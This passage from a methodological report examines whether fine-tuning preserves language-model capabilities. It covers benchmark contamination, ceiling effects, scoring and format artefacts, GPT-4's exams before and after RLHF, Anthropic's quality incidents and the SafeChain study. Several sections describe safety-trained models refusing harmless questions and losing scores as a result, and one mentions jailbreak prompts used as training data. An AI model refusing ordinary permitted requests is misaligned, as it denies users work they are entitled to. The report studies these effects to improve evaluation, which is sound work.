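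Hochlehnert and colleagues also compared scores on AIME exams from before and after the release of Qwen2.5 in September 2024. They tested Qwen2.5-Math-7B and three versions that other groups had trained further with reinforcement learning, averaging ten runs of each.

| Model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 20.7 | 8.7 |
| SimpleRL-Zoo | 22.7 | 10.7 |
| LIMR | 30.7 | 7.8 |
| Oat-Zero | 28.0 | 8.8 |

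LIMR gained ten points on the older exam and lost about one on the newer one, AIME 2025. Hochlehnert and colleagues interpret this pattern as overfitting to the older exam. Each exam has only 30 questions, though, so the 10.9-point gap between LIMR's two changes, the largest of the three gaps, has a standard error of roughly five points. AIME 2025 was also much harder for these models, but difficulty alone can't explain the missing gains, since another Qwen model rose from 7.3 to 26.0 per cent on it after fine-tuning on worked solutions. The evidence for overfitting to the older exam is therefore fairly good, but it doesn't show how much of LIMR's gain came from memorisation.

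### Test questions in the fine-tuning data

Fine-tuning data can hide a loss even if no training example repeats a test question. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) studied *semantic duplicates*, training examples that pose the same problem as a test item in different words. They fine-tuned one version of Olmo 3, a 7-billion-parameter model, on 10,000 ordinary examples. For a second version, they replaced 500 of those examples with reworked copies of 125 items from MuSR, a test of multi-step reasoning. They then tested both versions on the other 125 MuSR items.

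After five passes through the data, the clean and contaminated versions scored about the same. Over the next five, the clean version fell from 57.4 to 51.0 per cent, while the contaminated one finished at about 62 per cent, 11.4 points above the clean one. A developer using the contaminated data would have seen no decline. The test is too short to measure the 6.4-point fall precisely. Two Qwen models improved under clean fine-tuning, so they had no loss to hide, but their contaminated versions still finished about 10 and 11 points ahead of the clean ones, enough to hide a serious regression.

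When Spiesberger and colleagues fine-tuned Olmo 3 on exact copies of half the items in MBPP, a programming benchmark, accuracy rose by 16.6 points on those items and by 2.4 on the rest. On HumanEval, a similar benchmark, accuracy fell from 55.3 to 49.2 per cent. That fall could easily be chance, but a developer who tested only on the copied items would have had no reason to check for a loss.

Developers filter their training data, mostly for exact overlap with benchmarks. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on a family of open models, describes a search for 8-grams that also occur in benchmark items. Matches were rare. The highest rate was 0.026 per cent of documents, in the fine-tuning data for reasoning. The search can't find paraphrased or translated items, as the report notes.

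Spiesberger and colleagues found at least one semantic duplicate for every MBPP item and for 76 per cent of the items in CodeForces, a set of competitive programming problems. They then applied the filters from several model releases to these duplicates, and no single filter removed more than 6.5 per cent of them. Kirouane and Petrocheilos also report contamination in their Greek tests that standard checks missed.

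Checking the finished model for contamination is no more reliable. In *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025), researchers fine-tuned a small Qwen model on benchmark items and then used a statistical detector to identify them. At first the detector ranked a contaminated item above a clean one about 91 per cent of the time. After the model had gone through 280 steps of reinforcement learning, the detector did hardly better than chance, and the model's accuracy had risen. A clean result from such a detector is therefore weak evidence that a reasoning model never saw the test.

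### Whether contamination cancels

A developer might reply that contamination does not matter in a before-and-after comparison, because both models share the same original training, including any test items in it. Subtracting one score from the other should then cancel any inflation.

This doesn't hold even when the model remembers the same answers before and after fine-tuning. In the first row of the earlier table, the model would score 60 per cent before fine-tuning and 50 per cent after on skill alone. Memory adds 20 points to the first score and 25 to the second, because remembered answers help a weaker model more. The subtraction removes only 20 of those 25 points, so the measured loss is 5 points instead of 10.

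Fine-tuning can also restore a score advantage that a model gained from seeing test items in earlier training. In *The Impact of Post-training on Data Contamination*, Kocyigit and Yildirim (2026) trained two versions of each of four small models on 25 billion further tokens of text. The contaminated version also saw five copies of the GSM8K and MBPP test items near the start. After this training, the two versions' scores showed no consistent difference. The researchers then fine-tuned both versions on problems that contained no test items. On GSM8K, the contaminated version now led by more than two points in nearly every comparison, and by four in one. The larger models showed similar gaps on MBPP.

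This design addresses the cancellation argument directly, because the clean twin shows what fine-tuning would have done without contamination. A developer with only the contaminated model would have measured a change two to four points too favourable. When the models were fine-tuned to imitate worked solutions, the contaminated model's advantage did not extend to similar uncontaminated benchmarks. With reinforcement learning it partly did, so some of that advantage may have been real skill.

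The individual gaps are uncertain, so the consistency across models is better evidence than any one gap. On GSM8K's 1,319 items, the 95 per cent interval for a difference between two models near 50 per cent accuracy extends almost four points either way if it ignores that both models answered the same items, as the reported intervals did. Those intervals also leave out variation between training runs.

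Fine-tuning can make a model forget test solutions it has memorized. In *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) trained small models from scratch on text containing zero to 3,162 copies of the 5,000 MATH test problems, then fine-tuned them on MATH's separate training problems. Fine-tuning reduced the error in predicting the test solutions for models that had seen fewer than ten copies, but increased it for models that had seen more than ten.

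Schaeffer and colleagues also tested the heavily contaminated models on new problems, made by changing the numbers in the test problems. Fine-tuning reduced prediction error on these in 14 of 17 settings. The models were forgetting the test while getting better at similar problems, which looked like a regression on the original test. The largest model had only 344 million parameters, and the result concerns prediction error rather than accuracy, so the size of the effect in a modern model is unknown.

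Fine-tuning can strengthen or weaken a model's memory of test items, so a developer can't correct a contaminated score without knowing which happened. Contamination cancels out only if the change in memory happens to offset the dilution of the loss.

### Ceilings and floors

An item that both models always answer correctly can't show a loss, and neither can one that both always fail. This is why Kübler and colleagues could remove items that never flip and still detect changes. The drug guideline describes a similar problem with patients who would recover anyway, since a drug can't help them.

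Accuracy on most items near a ceiling or floor can still change, but only very slightly. If fine-tuning cuts the odds of a right answer (the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong) by 40 per cent on every item, the loss in accuracy depends heavily on how hard the items are.

| Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Loss (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 98% | 96.7% | 1.3 |
| 90% | 84.4% | 5.6 |
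| 50% | 37.5% | 12.5 |
| 20% | 13.0% | 7.0 |
| 2% | 1.2% | 0.8 |

Fine-tuning damage that lowers accuracy by 12.5 points on items of medium difficulty would lower it by less than two points on items easy enough for 98 per cent accuracy, so the model would pass a large benchmark of those easy items with a two-point margin.

A test cannot show a large loss if the original model already scores near the floor. Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 8.7 per cent on AIME 2025, so a claim that fine-tuning lowered its accuracy on that exam by less than ten points would be true even if the fine-tuned model could no longer write. On multiple-choice tests, the floor is the score expected from guessing. Spiesberger and colleagues used TrueDetective, a set of detective puzzles, to check whether training on MuSR affected related skills, but the original model scored only 28 per cent, and guessing gives about 24. They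 acknowledge that the flat scores on TrueDetective are therefore weak evidence.

Unlike contamination, a ceiling is visible in the score, and a developer can avoid it by testing on questions of medium difficulty. The developer should choose these questions using separate runs or another model. If the developer instead keeps only the questions that the original model got wrong in the comparison run, the original model scores zero on them, so the fine-tuned model can only match or beat it.

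Ceilings and contamination probably affect many of the same items. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) argues that easy questions are more likely to appear in training data, so most of the useful information in an old benchmark comes from a few hard items that have not leaked. Consistent with this, Spiesberger and colleagues found duplicates more often for the easier CodeForces problems. A benchmark can therefore have far fewer useful items than its size suggests. If only 40 of GPQA Diamond's 198 questions could still reveal a loss, and a fifth of those changed score after fine-tuning, the smallest margin those 40 could support would be about 18 points.

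### New, private and rewritten items

The most direct remedy for contamination is to use questions written after the developer collected all the training data, including the data for the fine-tune. The new questions don't need to be as hard as older ones, because the developer gives the original and fine-tuned models the same questions, but the scores must stay away from the ceiling and the floor. Difficulty matters more when researchers compare one model's scores on an old exam and a new one, because they can't easily separate contamination from a difference in difficulty.

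But new questions are scarce. At a discordance of 10 per cent, a five-point margin requires about 250 items, which is more than eight years of AIME questions. Programs can generate as many as needed, and Wu and colleagues generated 20 sets of 1,000 arithmetic problems, with one to 20 steps each. Those problems test only calculation, so a model that had lost its ability to prove a theorem could still do well on them.

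Keeping a benchmark private keeps its questions useful for longer, but outsiders can't check them for mistakes. Testing a model on another company's servers also means sending that company the questions.

Rewriting old questions takes less work than writing new ones. When Schaeffer and colleagues reworded the MATH problems or changed their numbers, even their most contaminated models scored almost zero, like the uncontaminated ones. The contaminated models had memorised the text and could do little else. Larger models may learn more from a leaked test than its wording. In Spiesberger and colleagues' experiments, fine-tuning Olmo 3 on exact copies of half of MuSR raised its accuracy on the other half from 66 to 87 per cent. Training on reworked versions raised it by about as much. A rewritten test would probably have shown much of the same gain, because the model had learned how MuSR questions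 work.

Spiesberger and colleagues therefore recommend adding a second benchmark from the same field, on which the model scores well above chance. If the score stayed steady on the first benchmark but fell on the second after fine-tuning, that would be a warning against claiming no regression, provided the second has enough questions to distinguish a real drop from noise.

### Damaged and unchanged models as controls

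A developer can also test the benchmark itself. A deliberately damaged model should show a loss, and an unchanged model run twice should not.

*Equifinality in Mixture of Experts* has a control of this kind. Besides the five designs that proved equivalent within a margin of 0.03, the researchers trained a model with a more conventional router, the component that chooses which experts process each token. Its prediction error was 0.033 lower than that of the best of the five, so the measurement could evidently detect differences between models. But this control was better than the five designs, not worse, and the difference only just exceeded the margin. Three models with cruder routers had higher error and are closer to a damaged model, though the researchers trained each only once.

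The damage in a control should be about as large as the loss the developer wants to rule out, since almost any test will catch a model that has collapsed. Moderate losses take more items to detect. Suppose the control newly fails 15 per cent of the items and newly passes 5 per cent, compared with the original model, for a net loss of ten points. A one-sided significance test would detect this about 35 per cent of the time with 30 items, 74 per cent with 100 and 99 per cent with 300. A control that fails the non-inferiority test is not enough to show that the benchmark can detect damage, because most undamaged models also fail that test on 30 items.

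The kind of damage used in the control also matters. Adding random noise to the weights would probably impair memory as well as skill, so the score would fall even on a contaminated benchmark, making the benchmark appear more sensitive than it is. A better control is a model fine-tuned in a way the developer worries about, such as on the short refusals that cut the reasoning scores of Xie and colleagues' model. If that control gets worse on new questions but keeps its score on the old ones, the old ones can't support a claim of no loss.

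Running the unchanged model twice and comparing the scores checks for false alarms. If the test shows a loss much more often than its error rate allows, something other than the weights is affecting the scores, perhaps a difference between servers. Passing this check doesn't by itself show that a benchmark can detect a real loss, because a benchmark that can't detect anything will always pass.

Training with random rewards is a useful control. In the Greek study, reinforcement learning with real rewards cut the share of answers missing the requested final line from 24 to 2.5 per cent, and random rewards had no such effect. This supports the conclusion that the real rewards caused the improvement. On MATH-500, random rewards did raise Qwen's score, which shows a problem with the test.

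### Losses that Anthropic's evaluations missed

In August and early September 2025, users of Anthropic's Claude models began to complain of worse answers. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) traces the problem to three bugs in the systems that run the models. In the worst hour, 16 per cent of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 were affected. Anthropic's incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), records that the company had identified the causes by 12 September. Nobody had fine-tuned the models, but users had noticed a real loss that the company's tests did not detect.

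In *Anthropic: A postmortem of three recent issues*, the programmer Simon Willison quotes Anthropic's explanation that its evaluations missed a decline in its model's performance partly because the model can often recover from a single error. If a test scores only the final result, a model that corrects an error gets the same mark as one that makes none, so adding more tasks of that kind would not have helped.

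Dilution may also have contributed. If a fault affects 16 per cent of requests and lowers their success rate by 20 percentage points, average accuracy falls by only 3.2 points. A larger benchmark could detect that drop if it ran on the faulty servers.

In a later case, in April 2026, Anthropic added an instruction to Claude Code, its programming tool, to keep answers short. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, several weeks of testing beforehand had shown no regressions. After users complained, the company removed lines from the instructions one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations, one of which showed a drop of 3 per cent for both models tested. One bad result among many evaluations could be chance, but the same drop in two models makes that less likely. Anthropic withdrew the instruction four days after releasing it.

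The same report describes a bug that made Claude forgetful by repeatedly deleting its earlier reasoning, but only in sessions that had been idle for more than an hour. A benchmark that starts every task in a new session and runs it without a pause would never have triggered the bug, however many tasks it had.

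## From benchmark scores to capabilities

Even a benchmark that can detect a loss measures only how a model performs with one prompt, one set of limits and one scoring rule. To claim that fine-tuning preserved the model's capabilities, a developer has to argue that each score shows what the model can do on that kind of task, and that a handful of scores is enough to judge its capabilities in general.

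### One set of answers, two scores

A program that marks mathematics answers must first find them in the model's text. The standard software for GSM8K has a strict rule, which accepts the final number only in one exact form, and a flexible one. Singh applied both to the same 1,000 answers from a small Qwen model and measured an accuracy of 23.2 per cent under the strict rule and 56.6 per cent under the flexible one. The strict rule rejected 617 answers as unreadable, for example because the model had written "$18" instead of "18". Another marking program found 336 of those 617 correct.

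If fine-tuning had only taught this model to leave out the dollar sign, its strict score could have risen by about 33 points without its arithmetic improving. Fine-tuning that taught a model to start adding the sign could have caused an equally large apparent loss of arithmetic ability.

Scores also depend on how the prompt is formatted. In a smaller test of the same model, Singh put the worked examples into separate turns of the conversation instead of a single message, and accuracy on 200 GSM8K questions fell by 6 points. Dropping the chat format lowered accuracy on GSM8K by 10 points but raised it on 400 MMLU questions by 4.5.

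Much stronger models have the same problem. In *The IOL-AI Challenge* (2026), a competition on linguistics puzzles, the marking program compared answers by position, so one missing line could cause every answer after it to be marked wrong. Light tidying of the output raised a Claude Opus model's score from 61.0 to 75.1.

### How fine-tuning moves a score without changing the ability

Safety training can make a model refuse harmless questions, and a marking program usually counts a refusal as a wrong answer. Suppose a safety-trained model refuses ten of GPQA Diamond's 198 questions because they mention toxic chemicals, and it would have answered seven of them correctly. Its score falls by 3.5 points although its ability in chemistry has not changed. How often this happens seems to depend on the model. *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026) compared public fine-tunes with their original models.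 On a measure of excessive refusal, every Qwen fine-tune did worse than its original, by 20 points on average, while the Llama fine-tunes did slightly better on average.

A change of answer format can have a much larger effect. In *Outside the Purview of the Reward*, Raj, Malik and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train a model that works in English and eight Indian languages. Its score on MATH rose from 48.7 to 84.8 per cent, while the share of responses with the final answer in a box, the convention for this benchmark, rose from 55.2 to 91.6 per cent. Accuracy among the boxed answers rose only from 91.1 to 92.6 per cent. By their calculation, more frequent boxing accounts for 95 per cent of the gain. They caution that they did not re-mark the unboxed answers more leniently, so the model may also have learned to solve more problems.

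Better formatting can also hide a loss. If boxing rose by the same amount while accuracy among boxed answers fell from 91 to 60 per cent, the share of problems with a correct boxed answer would still rise, from 50 to 55 per cent. In an extreme case, the original model scores zero, so its score can't fall. *Procedural-skill SFT across capacity tiers* (2026) describes an untuned Qwen model that scored 0 out of 200, mostly because it did not end its answers with the required line, although spot checks showed that its reasoning often reached the right answer.

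Longer reasoning lowers a model's score when the test limits the length of a response. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) mentions a bug that cut off answers on two mathematics contests until the team fixed it and ran them again. If fine-tuning makes a model's answers longer, so that the limit cuts off 10 per cent of them instead of 2, and 70 per cent of the additional cut-off answers would have been right, the score drops by 5.6 points. Users who allow longer answers would still get those right answers, but would wait longer for them.

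### Multiple-choice scores that stay the same

Many multiple-choice tests don't require the model to write anything. The software computes the probability the model assigns to each option and takes the most probable one as its answer. Refusals, unusual formats and unfinished reasoning can't affect such a score, so it measures knowledge fairly cleanly but is a poor guide to whether the model can still do the tasks it is used for.

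Shi, Kou and Zhou (2026), in *InstructReplay*, fine-tuned three models on 9,600 questions and short answers about new facts, once with technical documents and once with recent biomedical articles. They then compared each of the six fine-tuned models with the model it started from.

| Benchmark | How the software scores it | Average change (points) | Typical response length (words) |
|---|---|---|---|
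| MMLU (knowledge) | Probability of each option | −0.4 | none |
| IFEval (following instructions) | Written answer | −44.9 | 190, then 20 |
| BIG-Bench Hard (mixed reasoning) | Written answer | −36.0 | 122, then 54 |
| HumanEval+ (programming) | Written answer | −30.5 | 46, then 23 |
| MATH-500 | Written answer | −28.0 | 242, then 42 |

A developer who ran only MMLU would have reported no loss. Yet when asked to write a letter entirely in lower case urging a friend to vote, one of these models produced a single sentence that began with a capital. On BIG-Bench Hard, the share of answers that the marking program couldn't read rose from 6 to 45 per cent, so changed formatting explains a good part of that loss. The mathematics result is harder to interpret, because a model that stops writing out its steps will fail problems it could have solved by working through them. To find out whether the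 model has lost the ability, a developer can ask for full working and see whether the steps return.

Shi and colleagues blame the short training answers, which taught the models to give terse answers everywhere. Their remedy supports this explanation. When they also trained the models to stay close to their own earlier answers to general instructions, the average decline over the five benchmarks shrank from 28.1 to 2.4 points, and the models learned the new facts about as well as without this extra training.

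The difference can also go the other way. In the Greek study, Kirouane and Petrocheilos measured a loss of 3.0 points on commonsense questions, and the loss appeared in all 12 fine-tuned models. When they repeated the same 300 questions and asked for only the answer's letter, the loss became a gain of 1.7 points, and they withdrew the finding. But a format that suits one skill may not suit another. The letter-only prompt was useless for logic questions, where it reduced even the original model to 29.6 per cent, below the 33 per cent expected from guessing.

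### Checks on a single score

The simplest check is to count each model's refusals and unreadable answers, and to score every answer twice, once strictly and once leniently. The next table shows how the scores of 71 and 69 in the 100-item example could hide a much larger loss.

| Outcome | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Readable and right | 71 | 69 |
| Readable and wrong | 17 | 28 |
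| Unreadable, but right on inspection | 10 | 1 |
| Unreadable, and wrong on inspection | 2 | 1 |
| Refused | 0 | 1 |
| Strict score | 71 | 69 |
| Lenient score | 81 | 70 |

Here the original model solved 81 problems but formatted ten of the answers badly. Fine-tuning improved the model's formatting but made it worse at mathematics, so the strict score barely changed.

Lenient matching can also produce wrong scores, because a program that searches the text for anything resembling an answer will sometimes find one that the model didn't intend. For six weeks, the leaderboard of *OpenTWBench (Open Taiwan Benchmark)* (2026) used lenient matching whenever a model ignored the required format, so it marked the least compliant models most leniently. Correcting this changed 185 of 215 published scores, 49 of them by more than ten points. The benchmark now publishes the strict score, the lenient score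 and the share of readable answers side by side, which is a good example for a report on fine-tuning to follow.

Some researchers leave refusals and unreadable answers out of the score. *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026) does this, but it could extract an answer from 99.9 per cent of responses, so the choice made almost no difference. Leaving them out could make a large difference after safety training. If a model refuses 10 of 100 questions and gets 65 of the other 90 right, it scores 65 per cent with refusals counted as wrong and 72 per cent with refusals left out. If the original score was 71 per cent, the model has lost six points by the first method and gained one by the second.

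The other check is to try several prompts. In *Corpus Quality Improves, Retrieval Utility Does Not* (2026), fine-tuning lowered accuracy on multiple-choice benchmarks by 3.1 points when every model used the same prompt format, but by only 1.6 points when each used the format that suited it best. About half of the apparent loss therefore came from a mismatch between the fine-tuned models and the prompt. Developers who use this method should choose each model's prompt on questions separate from those used for scoring, as they should when choosing between checkpoints.

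### When a format failure is a real loss

Not every format failure is an artefact of the test. *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025) counts unreadable answers as wrong because they partly reflect a model's ability to follow instructions. But the software that extracts answers can also cause these failures. In that paper, it initially found no answer in 98 per cent of one Gemma model's Korean responses, compared with 13 per cent of its English ones. After the researchers improved the extraction, the failure rate was below 15 per cent for every model, so the software had caused most of the Korean failures. The researchers then read 160 of the remaining cases and found no valid final answer in any of them, so counting those as wrong seems fair.

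Whether a formatting failure matters depends on who or what uses the output. A person who asks for a price won't mind a dollar sign, but a program that expects a bare number may crash. Raj and colleagues also trained a second version of their model with more data in Indian languages. On benchmark tasks that required calls to several software tools in a single message, this version usually called only one, and its score fell close to zero. Given another turn, it made the missing call in 95 of the 96 cases they examined. A person chatting with the model would notice a short delay, but an automated system that reads only the first message would miss the later call.

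Their first version has a clearer fault. On XQuAD-Indic, which asks questions in Indian languages about a passage of text, the share of answers in English rose from 8.7 to 91.7 per cent. Its score roughly halved, and more lenient marking barely changed that. Getting an English answer to a Tamil question is a loss for the user, even if the model understood the passage well.

A lost ability may also be recoverable, but only with further training. Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, taught a small model facts about 100,000 invented people and trained it to answer questions about them. When they began to train it on new people, its accuracy on the old ones fell from nearly 100 to about 10 per cent within 150 steps. They then briefly retrained it on questions about half of the old people. Its accuracy on the other half, whose answers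 were not in the retraining data, returned to nearly 100 per cent, so the model had still stored the facts but had stopped producing them when asked. As *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (2026) points out, accuracy at a single moment can't show whether training has erased knowledge or only hidden it.

Most users can't retrain a model to recover a lost capability, so a developer who claims that a released model is as capable as before should count any loss that ordinary prompts don't reverse. Recovery through retraining can still be evidence for the narrower claim that fine-tuning did not erase knowledge. Anyone reporting results should state which of these claims they are making.

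### GPT-4's exams before and after fine-tuning

OpenAI based an early and influential claim of no capability loss on an average over many small tests. It gave GPT-4 the multiple-choice parts of 28 exams before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a kind of fine-tuning that rewards answers people prefer. The average score went from 73.7 to 74.0 per cent, and OpenAI concluded that this training had not substantially altered the model's capability. Scores on individual exams changed much more. The next table shows six of them, with the net change in correct answers calculated from the number of questions.

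| Exam | Questions | Before RLHF | After RLHF | Net change in right answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAT Math | 58 | 91.4% | 86.2% | −3 |
| GRE Quantitative | 40 | 57.5% | 67.5% | +4 |
| AP Calculus BC | 45 | 66.7% | 57.8% | −4 |
| AP Microeconomics | 30 | 90.0% | 76.7% | −4 |
| AP Chemistry | 60 | 58.3% | 71.7% | +8 |
| MKSAP (medical knowledge) | 1,080 | 77.9% | 74.7% | −34 |

After RLHF, the model's SAT Math score fell and its GRE Quantitative score rose, but each change amounts to only three or four questions, which is weak evidence that RLHF harmed or improved its mathematics. Even if the model lost exactly three SAT answers and gained none, the one-sided p-value would be 0.125. Across all six mathematics exams in the set, which total 233 questions, gains and losses cancel exactly.

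These exams were also too short to show that nothing was lost. OpenAI did not publish how many questions changed score, but if 20 per cent did on SAT Math, the upper limit on the loss is nearly 15 percentage points. Across all 28 exams, 13 scores rose and 15 fell, and the changes varied only slightly more than chance alone would produce if the same share of questions changed score on each exam.

The average change is more reliable. If we treat the 28 changes as a sample, the average has a standard error of about 1.3 points, small enough to rule out an average loss of more than about two points. But this average gives a 25-question contest as much weight as the 1,080 medical questions. If every question counts equally, the small gain becomes an even smaller loss, with seven fewer correct answers out of 3,338.

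The medical exam is the only result that was probably more than noise. At a discordance of 20 per cent, the 90 per cent interval for its loss runs from 0.9 to 5.4 points. One such result among 28 could still be chance. However, in *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems*, Nori, King and colleagues (2023) found that the original GPT-4 did better than the released model by 3 to 5 per cent across a set of medical benchmarks. One of these had 2,173 practice questions for the US medical licensing exam, enough to make a difference of that size convincing.

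Nori and colleagues configured the software to allow only a valid letter as a reply, so refusals and unreadable answers can't explain the difference, but the prompt explains part of it. On the six parts of the licensing exam materials, the released model trailed by an average of 4.1 points when the prompt contained no examples, but by only 1.5 when it contained five. The fine-tuned model apparently relied more on examples to answer questions it had the knowledge to answer.

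OpenAI compared only multiple-choice answers. It left out the exams' essays and other free-response questions because its method of collecting those answers probably favoured a model trained to follow instructions. That was reasonable, but the comparison therefore does not cover open-ended work, where Shi and colleagues later found most of the damage in their own models.

### No loss on any of several benchmarks

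An average score can hide a large loss on one benchmark. If a model loses ten points on one of five benchmarks and nothing on the others, its average falls by only two points, and a gain on another benchmark can offset even that. Shi and colleagues prevent this offsetting by counting every gain as zero before they average, and they also report the largest single decline. However, their average overstates losses, because chance alone makes some scores fall and gains no longer cancel those declines. With a standard error of 3.5 points on each benchmark, a model that lost nothing would show an average decline of about 1.4 points.

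Developers often want to make the stronger claim that fine-tuning caused no important loss on any of the benchmarks. To support this claim, the model must pass a separate non-inferiority test on every benchmark, each with its own margin.

The developer does not need a stricter threshold for each benchmark, because the claim requires all of them to pass. Researchers who run many tests usually need one because each extra test makes it more likely that at least one gives a false result. Here, if the claim is false, the model has lost at least the margin on some benchmark, and that benchmark has at most a 5 per cent chance of passing. The other benchmarks must pass too, which can only make a false claim less likely.

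Requiring every test to pass lowers statistical power. If fine-tuning reduced no capabilities and each of five independent tests has an 80 per cent chance of passing, all five pass with a probability of 0.8⁵, or 33 per cent.

| Benchmarks | Chance that all pass, at 80% power each | Power each needs for an 80% chance that all pass | Items each needs, compared with a single benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
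| 1 | 80% | 80% | 1.0 times |
| 3 | 51% | 93% | 1.6 times |
| 5 | 33% | 96% | 1.8 times |
| 10 | 11% | 98% | 2.2 times |
| 28 | 0.2% | 99% | 2.7 times |

With a two-point margin and a discordance of 10 per cent, each of five benchmarks would need about 2,800 items, instead of the 1,550 needed for one benchmark alone. All five are more likely to pass if their results are correlated, as they may be when the claim covers a training method, because one bad run can lower several scores at once. Even without a power calculation, it is clear that GPT-4's exams would fail this test, because six of the 28 show an observed loss of more than five points. The results could not support the claim that no exam lost five points or more, although all six losses may well be due to chance.

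Kübler and colleagues combine benchmarks to detect a drop in capabilities, which is the reverse of showing that there was none. Their null hypothesis is that no benchmark got worse, and they look for evidence that at least one did. Besides the pooled test and the test of the largest drop, they use Fisher's method, which combines the p-values from the separate benchmarks. For example, five p-values of 0.15, each weak evidence alone, give a combined p-value of 0.04. In their simulations, the pooled test worked best when the damage affected all benchmarks, the test of the largest drop worked best when it affected one, and Fisher's method did fairly well in both cases.

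A developer should probably run these tests, because they can detect a small loss that is spread over many benchmarks. But a non-significant result doesn't show that there was no loss, so it can't replace the requirement that every benchmark pass its own test.

### Skills that no benchmark in the set covers

If a model passes on five benchmarks, the result covers the skills those five test. Confidence intervals on those scores don't extend to other skills, because developers don't choose benchmarks at random from everything a model can do. They tend to pick familiar ones, which cluster around mathematics, programming and exam questions.

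A model's score on one benchmark can be a poor guide to its score on another. *Unlocking Lossless Speedups in LLMs via Discrete Diffusion* (2026) reports results for a Qwen model before and after fine-tuning on OpenThoughts. On two mathematics benchmarks, where the original model was already near the ceiling, accuracy slipped from 96.0 to 95.2 per cent (GSM8K) and from 96.2 to 94.8 per cent (MATH-500). On two programming benchmarks, it fell from 94.4 to 77.8 per cent (HumanEval) and from 88.7 to 78.1 per cent (MBPP). Testing only on the mathematics benchmarks would have missed the loss in programming, even though they have more than 1,800 items between them.

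Fine-tuning can affect two similar skills differently. After the reinforcement learning described earlier, Raj and colleagues' first model improved by 11.7 points at finding answers in English passages but got 19.3 points worse at the same task in Indian languages. The training had rewarded mathematics, structured data, office tools and multiple-choice answers, none of which required a written reply in an Indian language. Raj and colleagues suspect that this gap in the rewards caused the loss, but they haven't isolated the cause. Their second model had nearly the same average over all benchmarks as the first, but it was far better at the Indian-language tasks where the first had declined. It was also 13 points worse than the first on a programming benchmark and 14 points worse on MMLU-Pro.

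Rewarding whole answers did not prevent such losses. In a later round, Raj and colleagues trained the second model using rewards from another model that scored its complete responses. In 20 steps, the second model's score for finding answers in Indian-language passages fell from 50.4 to 17.7. They suggest that the scoring model may have rated fuller explanations above short quotations from the text.

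The fine-tuning data can suggest what to test. A model trained on short answers should be tested on long ones, and a model trained on English data should be tested in other languages. A model trained on refusals should be tested on harmless questions about chemistry, medicine and computer security. XSTest, for example, contains 250 safe requests that resemble dangerous ones. *Text Capability Loss in Vision-Language Adaptation* (2026) found that training language models to handle images lowered scores most on tasks that require a controlled output format, with average losses of 5.6 to 8.5 points, much of which a set of knowledge tests would have missed.

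Fine-tuning can cause damage so basic that developers may not think to write a benchmark for it. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues, 2026) describes models fine-tuned on school science questions that require a one-letter answer. Accuracy on those questions rose, but some of the models also gave one-letter replies to dangerous requests that called for a refusal or an explanation. An automatic judge classified many of those replies as unsafe. Developers could have concluded that such a model had become dangerous, when it had largely stopped holding a conversation.

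Reading 50 replies to ordinary requests would have revealed the problem in minutes. If all 50 are sound, then by the bound given earlier for unchanged items, fine-tuning has spoiled at most about 6 per cent of such replies, which rules out a collapse but not a loss of a few points.

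## How papers and laboratories have supported the claim

Papers on safety training often support the claim of no capability loss with two scores that look close. Some add error bars, report that the change was not significant, or set a limit that the measured loss must not exceed. Few declare a margin in advance and test against it, as Yuan did with eight Qwen checkpoints. These kinds of evidence justify very different conclusions, even when the papers use similar wording.

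### SafeChain: close scores on six benchmarks

In *SafeChain*, Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2025) tried to make reasoning models safer without weakening their mathematics or programming. These models write a long chain of reasoning before they answer, whereas most safety data contain only answers. The team took 50,000 requests from WildJailbreak, a collection that includes prompts meant to get round a model's safety training. They had a 70-billion-parameter DeepSeek model answer each request five times, and kept the requests for which an automatic checker classified all five answers as safe. They then used one answer to each remaining request, including its reasoning, to build a training set of 40,000 examples.

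They fine-tuned two smaller DeepSeek models, R1-7B and R1-8B, on these examples. For comparison, they fine-tuned both on WJ-40K, which pairs the same requests with safe GPT-3.5 answers that contain no reasoning. They concluded that SafeChain made the models safer and preserved their performance on all six reasoning benchmarks.

| Benchmark | R1-7B before | After WJ-40K | After SafeChain | R1-8B before | After WJ-40K | After SafeChain |
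|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 81.0 | 75.7 | 79.5 | 74.1 | 69.7 | 74.1 |
| MATH-500 | 83.4 | 79.4 | 83.6 | 86.6 | 70.0 | 83.2 |
| AIME 2024 | 40.0 | 33.3 | 33.3 | 16.7 | 16.7 | 43.3 |
| HumanEval | 39.0 | 62.2 | 63.4 | 45.1 | 51.2 | 54.9 |
| MBPP | 38.9 | 48.9 | 49.7 | 28.3 | 28.6 | 29.9 |
| LiveCodeBench | 39.3 | 14.5 | 39.6 | 40.4 | 17.4 | 40.5 |

Some scores rose substantially after SafeChain training. R1-7B solved 40 more of HumanEval's 164 problems, and R1-8B answered 13 AIME questions correctly instead of 5. Safety examples are unlikely to have taught the models that much. Jiang and colleagues used greedy decoding, and Yuan and colleagues found that under this setting, rounding errors alone can give a reasoning model's AIME score a standard deviation of nine points. Repetition may also have affected the AIME result. These models tend to repeat themselves, so Jiang's team penalized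 repeated text, but only in the programming tests. If R1-8B often got stuck in a loop on AIME questions and fine-tuning made this rarer, its score would have risen without any new mathematical ability.

The two WJ-40K models are useful as damaged controls. They lost 25 and 23 points on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, so that benchmark can reveal damage. But they gained 23 and 6 points on HumanEval, so a higher HumanEval score after SafeChain training is poor evidence that programming ability survived. The LiveCodeBench scores changed by less than half a point after SafeChain training, and they are the strongest support for the paper's claim.

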